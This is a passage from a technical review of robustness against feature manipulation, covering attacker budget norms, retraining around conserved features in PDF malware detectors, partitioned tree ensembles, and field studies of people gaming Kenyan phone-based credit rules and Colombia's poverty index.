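Evening out the weights reduces accuracy little if many covariates carry similar information. If two entries on a sheet always agree, the agency can split a weight of 4 between them as 2 and 2. Honest producers get the same estimates, and the shift an L1 attacker can cause falls by half. If only a few covariates are informative, moving weight to the others makes the estimates less accurate.

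Dohmatob and Scetbon work out this case for linear regression. Of $d$ independent covariates, $s$ have a true weight of 1 and the rest have a true weight of 0. They find an attack size below which the true weights are close to the best possible defence. Above it, any predictor that keeps some accuracy is much easier to damage than one that ignores the covariates altogether. All of this holds up to constant factors. In standard deviations of a covariate, the threshold is $s^{1/p - 1/2}$ for an attacker with an $L_p$ budget:

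| Informative covariates | L1 attacker | L2 attacker | L∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |

The threshold is the budget at which an attacker can move the estimate by as much as it normally varies between honest sheets. A larger number of informative covariates makes a predictor safer against L1 attackers, because each covariate accounts for a smaller part of the estimate, but less safe against L∞ attackers, who can use all of them at once. An agency with few informative covariates therefore has little to gain from retraining against sparse attacks, and it also has the fewest covariates to protect.

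Retraining can work much better if the weights are uneven and the attacks dense. Dohmatob and Scetbon consider true weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, against an L∞ attacker with a budget of $1/\log d$. As the number of covariates grows, the error of the true weights under attack stays large, while the best achievable error goes to zero. With 400 covariates and no noise, their formula gives the true weights a mean squared error of 1.20 under attack. Keeping only the six largest weights reduces this to 0.57, but gives an error of 0.15 on unattacked data. Dropping the other 394 weights helps because they add little to the agency's accuracy but let an attacker who can nudge every covariate move the prediction a lot.

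Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, apply the same idea to images. They compress each image into a few numbers, each a weighted sum of pixels, and then classify these numbers. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) gives nearly every pixel some weight in each sum, while a sparse variant sets most of the weights to zero. On handwritten digits and a two-class photograph task, classifiers built on the sparse version lost accuracy more slowly under strong attacks than those built on ordinary PCA.

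Their theory covers L2 and L∞ attackers and attributes the gain to smaller dual norms. This explanation is convincing for L∞ but less so for L2, because in their formulation the weights in each weighted sum have Euclidean length 1 in both versions. For example, four weights of 0.5 have the same length as a single weight of 1. The single weight has a smaller total (1 rather than 2), which helps against L∞ attackers, but a larger maximum (1 rather than 0.5), which helps an L1 attacker. The result therefore gives a defender who expects sparse attacks no reason to concentrate the weights.

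For neural networks, the penalty has no simple exact form, so researchers usually train on simulated attacks. Arce and colleagues trained a wine network against a learned attacker, and their result is much stronger evidence than the SVM experiments that such training works on nonlinear predictors, though only for L2 attacks.

### Retraining around covariates that attackers can't change

The penalties so far treat every covariate as exposed. If the agency has protected some of them, the attacker's largest shift is $\varepsilon\|w_U\|_*$, which involves only the unprotected weights, so the penalty should apply only to those weights. If the agency tests sugar and accepts the same loss of accuracy as in the first table, the best weights against an L1 attacker are (3, 1, 1, 0.5), and the largest shift falls to 1. The shift is 2 if the agency only tests sugar or only retrains.

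In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tried this on detectors of malicious PDF files. They call a feature conserved if an attacker can't change it on its own without breaking the malicious function. For example, a file that runs a hidden script when opened needs an object that holds the script and an instruction to run it. No one has to guard these features, because the attack depends on them.

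They studied four detectors, all SVMs with curved decision boundaries. SL2013 records which of 6,087 structural paths a file contains. A structural path is a route from the root of the file to an object. Hidost is a later version that merges paths with similar meanings and uses 961 of them. The other two detectors are variants of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata. One variant keeps the standardised values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

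The main attack, EvadeML, alters actual files. It repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, keeps the versions the detector scores as most harmless, and runs them in an isolated test system to check that they still do damage. Tong and colleagues attacked each detector with 100 malicious files and counted how often EvadeML failed.

They then retrained the detectors in two ways. One used files that EvadeML had produced. The other used a simulated attacker who changes feature values directly and is penalized for the squared size of the change. Most research on robust training represents attacks in this second way. In both cases they added the successful attacks to the training data, retrained, attacked again and repeated.

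| Detector | Original | Retrained on simulated changes to features | Retrained on EvadeML's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate, full values | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100% | 100% | not needed |

For the two structure-based detectors, simulated attacks were a poor substitute for real ones, probably because the simulated attacker can delete the objects that make a file dangerous. The detector then trains on harmless files labeled malicious and learns to rely less on the features that real attackers can't remove.

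Tong and colleagues therefore repeated the simulated attacks with the conserved features held fixed. They report that this made retraining effective for the structure-based detectors as well. This experiment is closer to the proposed defence than any in the previous section, because they retrained the predictor around covariates the attacker can't change and then reran the attack's search against it.

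However, it does not support ranking covariates by influence. A penalty that keeps only the most useful features did not recover the conserved ones, and the reduced detectors were not robust. Some of the features that best separate malicious from harmless files only reflect attackers' carelessness. For example, a missing author name is a good sign of malware until attackers start filling it in. Some conserved features are also common in harmless files, so they are weak evidence of malware on their own. A defender therefore has to identify conserved features by working out which features the attack needs.

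Retraining Hidost on simulated changes also made it worse at detecting malicious files that had not been altered. It still ranked malicious files above harmless ones more than 99 percent of the time, but it caught noticeably fewer malicious files when the threshold allowed a false alarm rate below 1 percent. Retraining on EvadeML's files did not cause this drop.

In the last row of the table, replacing each value with a yes or no raised PDFRate from 2 to 100 percent without any retraining, which surprised the researchers. Much of the increase probably comes from limiting how far each covariate can move. An attacker who adds a hundred harmless objects can change a count a lot but can change a yes or no only once.

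### Equivalent covariates

A covariate may be essential to an attack and still be easy to disguise. Tong and colleagues wrote an attack that replaces words such as "JavaScript" inside a PDF with numeric codes for the same letters. A PDF reader decodes them and runs the script, but the feature extractor the team used for PDFRate does not recognise the word, so the feature that should record the script is zero even though the attack still needs it.

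Detectors retrained on simulated changes, with the conserved features held fixed, stayed robust to this attack and several others, including ones that defeat the conserved features. Detectors retrained on files generated by EvadeML were fragile against other attacks. The simulated attacks were less realistic than EvadeML's but covered a wider range of changes.

Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, studied attackers who replace one feature with an equivalent one, such as by using a synonym or changing letters in a word. They found that reducing the number of features, a standard step in building a classifier, has severe shortcomings against these attackers.

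Suppose a spam filter is trained on the words "free", "gratis" and "complimentary", and gives each a weight of 1. A spammer who replaces "free" with "gratis" does not change the score. If the designer keeps only "free", because it is the most common, and the filter gives it a weight of 2, the same replacement lowers the score by 2. In general, replacing word $i$ with word $j$ lowers the score by $w_i - w_j$, so the weights should be equal within each group of equivalent words, though they can differ between groups.

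Here the attacker moves to a covariate that has no influence because the designer left it out. A rating agency that tests for sugar but ignores sweeteners has the same weakness. The residual-shift formula describes a different problem, in which the attacker moves to the next most influential covariate.

Li and Vorobeychik offer a simple heuristic for handling substitution and a more general method that accounts for the attacker's best response when selecting features and weights. They report that the general method clearly outperforms earlier ones. The designer could also treat equivalent words as a single covariate. Hidost does something similar by merging paths with the same meaning, but it was even easier to evade than SL2013 before retraining. Merging prevents only the substitutions the designer has thought of, and EvadeML could also insert and delete other objects.

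### A guarantee from splitting the covariates

The designer can also limit each covariate's influence without knowing which covariates an attacker will change. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who can change any $b$ covariates by any amount. They randomly divide the covariates into $2b+1$ non-overlapping groups, train one decision tree on each group, and combine the trees' predictions by voting.

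An attacker who changes $b$ covariates can affect at most $b$ of the trees, since each covariate belongs to only one group. The other $b+1$ trees are a majority, and their votes do not change. With $b = 1$ and four covariates, the juice agency could train one tree on sugar, one on acidity, and one on clarity and colour. A producer who falsifies one covariate would then change at most one of the three votes.

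The guarantee holds for every choice of $b$ covariates, including the most influential ones, so there is no need to rank them by influence. In effect, it limits each covariate to one vote in $2b+1$, much as an L∞ penalty limits the size of each weight.

An unchanged majority can still be wrong, though. If one of the three trees already misjudges a juice, a producer who flips one more changes the result. Calzavara and colleagues therefore repeat the random split many times and pool the trees. If an attacker changes $k$ covariates, the result is certain to stay correct as long as the share of trees that were right before the attack exceeds

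$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2b+1}.$$

For $k = 2$, this is 90 percent of the trees if $b = 2$ and 68 percent if $b = 5$. Preparing for a stronger attacker than one expects can therefore help, as long as the trees remain accurate with fewer covariates each.

They compared their method with an ordinary random forest and with the random subspace method, which trains each tree on a random fifth of the covariates, and these sets can overlap. The table shows accuracy when the attacker makes the most damaging changes to one or two covariates. The 178 wines come from a different dataset than the rated white wines.

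| Data | Method | Unaltered | One changed | Two changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, 57 covariates | Random forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| | Random subspaces | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| | Partition, b = 5 | 86% | 83% | 77% |
| Wines, 13 covariates | Random forest | 98% | 87% | 15% |
| | Random subspaces | 97% | 92% | 71% |
| | Partition, b = 5 | 95% | 92% | 79% |
| Breast tumours, 30 covariates | Random forest | 96% | 91% | 80% |
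| | Random subspaces | 96% | 92% | 87% |
| | Partition, b = 5 | 95% | 93% | 90% |

Accuracy on unaltered data falls by 10 percentage points for spam but only 1 to 3 for the others. For spam, random subsets alone provide most of the protection against a single change. The strict partition adds 1 point to that protection, and 7 points when the attacker can change two covariates.

Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, show why the ordinary forest is fragile on spam. They trained 100 trees on a spam dataset with 57 features and found that nine of the features appeared in at least 80 of the trees. Their remedy comes closer to relying less on exposed covariates. When a tree chooses which feature to split on, they favour features that are hard for an attacker to change and penalise those that, when changed, would often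 turn a "spam" verdict into "not spam". They also use a random selection of trees for each prediction. They report better robustness than an ordinary forest on spam and network traffic, but their method requires estimates of how hard each feature is to change and how often changing it would flip the verdict, which the partition does not need.

The partition also allows a quick check of individual predictions. For each sample, Calzavara and colleagues count the trees that an attacker could reach by changing the most widely used covariates, and assume that all of those trees' predictions would flip. On the tumour data with two changes and $b = 5$, this certifies 89 percent accuracy, while an exhaustive search finds 90 percent. With $b = 1$, it certifies nothing, although the actual accuracy is 67 percent.

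The guarantee covers attackers who change a few covariates by any amount, but not those who change all of them slightly, because changing every covariate can affect every tree. An L1 budget doesn't bring an attack under the guarantee unless the resulting attack is sparse. The L1 attack on the white wine data changed six of the eleven covariates, and withstanding any six changes would require thirteen groups, which is more than the number of covariates.

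Protecting some covariates could reduce the accuracy lost to the partition, because a covariate that the attacker can't change can go into every group without weakening the guarantee. If the wine agency measured density and sugar itself and prepared for two changes, each of its five trees could use both measurements plus one or two of the nine declared values. Without the measurements, each tree would have only two or three covariates, and most trees would have neither density nor sugar.

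## Field evidence from people who manipulate real scores

The attackers discussed so far have mostly been search algorithms, which can use a gradient to adjust every covariate at once. A loan applicant has to guess what the lender's rule rewards, or read an explanation of it, and then make the effort to change a covariate. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya that paid people to do this, and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), by the same authors, gives fuller results.

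### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Many Kenyan lenders decide on small loans based on how applicants use their phones, and some borrowers have learned to exploit this. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out one lender's approval rule, then took \$30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Financial regulations prevented the team from lending money, so they built an app that paid rewards instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use and gave each participant a new challenge every week, of one of three kinds:

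- In control weeks, the payment was the same whatever the participant did.
- In simple challenges, the payment depended on one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The team chose the behaviour and the rate at random, and some rates were negative.
- In complex challenges, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if a linear rule judged from their phone use that they were, say, high earners. Some saw only this target. Others also saw the rule itself and a calculator for trying out different patterns of phone use.

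The app counted calls and texts itself, so participants couldn't misreport them, but they could still send more texts. Independent measurement stops people from lying about a covariate, but they can still change it. Similarly, a laboratory test catches a producer who overstates how much sugar the juice contains, but not one who adds sugar to it.

### What each change costs

The team assumed that changing a behaviour gets harder the further a person has already moved it. If a rule pays $\beta_k$ for each unit of behaviour $k$, a participant chooses the changes $\delta_k$ that maximise

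$$\sum_k \beta_k\delta_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k c_k\delta_k^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \delta_k = \frac{\beta_k}{c_k}.$$

The cost $c_k$ is therefore the reward divided by the response. The team estimated it by comparing people's behaviour in simple challenges with their behaviour in control weeks. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost (cents per squared unit) | Extra units per week for 1 cent each |
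|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The costs also vary between people. The team divided each person's costs by their ability, $\gamma_i$, and estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of ability finds manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

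These costs are inferred from noisy data. In a direct comparison, a reward of one cent per text raised the number sent by about 25 a week, with a standard error of 16. The responses to the rewards were clearly different from zero when taken together, but the estimates for individual behaviours were imprecise. Some rewards may also have affected other behaviours. Paying for missed incoming calls increased the number of texts sent, perhaps because people texted friends asking them to ring. Only 5.4 percent of such side effects were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, about what chance would produce, and the cost model leaves them out.

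Asking people to guess the costs worked less well. In a survey, 171 people predicted how Kenyans would respond to the rewards, and the costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. For seven behaviours used in the rules, the implied costs ranged from 3.8 to 5.9, while the measured costs differed by a factor of about 100. A defender who relies on intuition about which covariates are hard to fake could therefore be badly wrong.

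### Few behaviours or many

With these costs, participants behave like the L2 attacker with a separate price factor for each covariate, and $c_k$ is the square of that factor. The model therefore assumes that people change every behaviour the rule rewards, at least a little. With an L1-like cost, people would send no extra texts if the reward per text were below a fixed cost per text, and as many as they could if it were above.

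The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) compares people's responses to different reward rates. Averaged over behaviours, the response rose roughly in proportion to the reward, although people responded less to negative rates. This favours an L2-like cost, but only for the group as a whole. The average would also rise in proportion to the reward if each participant had a fixed price per text and these prices were evenly spread, because the share of people who responded would rise in proportion.

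The simple challenges rewarded one behaviour at a time, so they can't show how people divide their effort among behaviours. The complex rules used at most three behaviours, partly so that participants could read them on a small screen. The table shows what happened when participants saw the standard rule for identifying high earners. The predictions use the estimated costs for someone with an ability of 1, and standard errors are in brackets.

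| | Calls made | Texts sent | Texts received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per unit (cents) | 0.625 | −0.395 | 0.065 |
| Predicted change | +1.3 | −11.3 | +1.8 |
| Observed change | +13.7 (12.9) | −17.5 (11.0) | −6.5 (18.8) |
| Share of predicted gain | 15% | 83% | 2% |

On average, people made more calls and sent fewer texts, which the rule rewarded, but all three changes could be due to chance. The averages would also look the same whether every participant changed both behaviours or half changed one and half the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people make sparse or dense changes.

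The last row matters more for protection. Each behaviour adds $\beta_k^2/c_k$ to the predicted payment, and texts sent account for most of the total because they are so easy to change. An attack under an L2-like penalty can thus depend almost entirely on one covariate, which here is not the one with the largest weight. A defender who ranked these three behaviours by weight would protect calls and remove 15 percent of the predicted gain, while protecting texts sent would remove 83 percent.

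### A rule that expects people to respond

The team's estimator chooses the weights that will predict best after people have responded to them. It minimises the average of

$$\Big(y_i - \alpha - \sum_k \beta_k\Big(x_{ik} + \gamma_i\frac{\beta_k}{c_k}\Big)\Big)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the payment the person should get, $x_{ik}$ is their natural behaviour and $\alpha$ is a constant. If ability is unrelated to everything else and $\alpha$ takes its best value, this average equals

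$$\text{error on natural behaviour} + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma)\Big(\sum_k \frac{\beta_k^2}{c_k}\Big)^2 .$$

The second term depends on how much ability varies because the rule could simply subtract any increase in score that was the same for everyone. The sum in brackets is the square of the dual norm for an L2 budget that weights each behaviour by how hard it is to change. The estimator therefore penalises large weights, as robust training does, but most heavily on behaviours that are easy to change.

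In one of the team's simulations, the first of three behaviours is the most informative and the easiest to change, and half of the people find manipulation ten times as easy as the rest. Ordinary regression gives the first behaviour a weight of 3.01. Its mean squared error is 0.25 before people respond and about 4,200 afterwards, because the half who manipulate more easily raise their scores by about 91 and the others by 9. Retraining on the manipulated data produces a rule that fails in a different way, and further retraining alternates between the two. The new estimator lowers the first behaviour's weight to 0.29. It raises the weight on the second, a correlated behaviour that is twice as hard to change, from 0.10 to 0.50. Its mean squared error is 7.3 before people respond and 6.9 afterwards.

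In Kenya, the team compared their estimator with LASSO, a standard regression with an L1 penalty on the weights. For the income challenge, their rule deducted 0.107 cents per text sent, compared with 0.395 cents under LASSO. It also used evening texts instead of texts received, but the reward for calls was nearly the same. The table gives the typical error of the payments across all eight characteristics that the complex challenges targeted.

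| | LASSO | New estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reward for changing | \$3.66 | \$3.74 |
| Participants saw only the target | \$3.78 | \$3.71 |
| Participants saw the rule | \$4.64 | \$4.13 |

When participants could see the rule, the new estimator's error was 11 percent lower than LASSO's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone it was 5 percent lower, which could easily be chance. Revealing the LASSO rule increased its error by 23 percent. The new estimator's revealed rule had an error only 9 percent above that of the hidden LASSO rule.

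The gain is probably larger than for a typical prediction task, because the team preferred characteristics for which the two methods gave clearly different rules. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income and in intelligence scores, so reducing a rule's weights for those two could lose little accuracy. Because the two rules differed in their covariates, weights and constants all at once, we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from moving weight away from behaviours that are easy to manipulate and how much came from smaller weights in general.

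The team also simulated a simpler policy of dropping the half of the behaviours that were easier to manipulate. For income, this nearly matched the new estimator, with a predicted error of \$3.60 compared with \$3.59, while LASSO's was \$3.88. For intelligence, it did slightly worse than LASSO because it removed useful information.

Participants exploited the visible LASSO rules much less than the model predicted, producing an error of \$4.64 rather than \$7.78. For the new estimator, the model predicted an error of \$4.02 and the actual error was \$4.13. The estimated costs were accurate enough to find a safer rule, but not to predict how much manipulation would increase the error of an unsafe one.

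When participants saw only the target, 61 percent of the average changes went against the direction the rule rewarded, which is worse than random guessing. When they could see the rule, 75 percent went in the right direction. Hiding the rule helped more here than hiding the network's architecture did in the wine experiment. But each challenge lasted only a week, compared with the months the fraudster with 30 SIM cards had, and participants could not test their guesses before being paid.

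### Colombia's poverty index

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed families for a "Census of the Poor". A computer program used their answers about utilities, housing, family members and education to calculate a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover examined the records of about 18 million people in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010). According to Björkegren and colleagues, a later version of that paper estimates that manipulation of the scores corresponded to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

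Municipal officials learned the formula some time after July 1997. A sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility limit of 47, as if someone had moved families from just above it to the eligible side. This is what one would expect of steering attackers, who gain nothing by pushing a score far below the limit.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, so most of the manipulation must have happened in the answers rather than in the final score. They also found municipalities where many families interviewed in the same month had almost identical answers. Of these families, 97 percent had scores below 47, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997.

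Near-identical answers suggest that someone copied whole questionnaires. Copying changes many covariates with little more effort than changing one, so the effort is per form, and neither an L1 nor an L2 constraint describes it well. But nobody knows these families' true answers, so we can't tell how many covariates were falsified. Families close to the limit may have needed only one false answer. People also reportedly hid their assets or borrowed children, which would have misled even an honest interviewer.

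National agencies asked similar questions in household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which families had no reason to lie. Scores calculated from these surveys show no break at 47, so a change in the economy probably did not cause the break in the census scores. The surveys are the closest thing in this case to an independent measurement of the covariates. But if the government had used them to decide who got insurance, people would have had a reason to falsify those answers too.

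The release of the formula showed politicians how to alter answers, and they gained a new reason to do so at about the same time. In earlier years, many people had thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and local politicians had held more interviews around elections. People gradually learned that they needed a low score, which gave politicians a reason to change the answers. The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were close. It was smaller where there were more community organisations and newspaper readers, which fits the idea that scrutiny discourages cheating, although such municipalities may differ in other ways. Camacho and Conover also cite research that found manipulation by individuals under a second census.

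As safeguards, the first census sent interviewers door to door and used a questionnaire and scoring program supplied by the central government. But the municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers, and their politicians could win votes by making more families eligible. Checking a covariate protects it only if the checkers don't gain from a false value. In a few municipalities, many families had recorded scores of zero, which no set of answers could produce. Someone had evidently overwritten the scores themselves, and protecting every covariate would not have prevented that.
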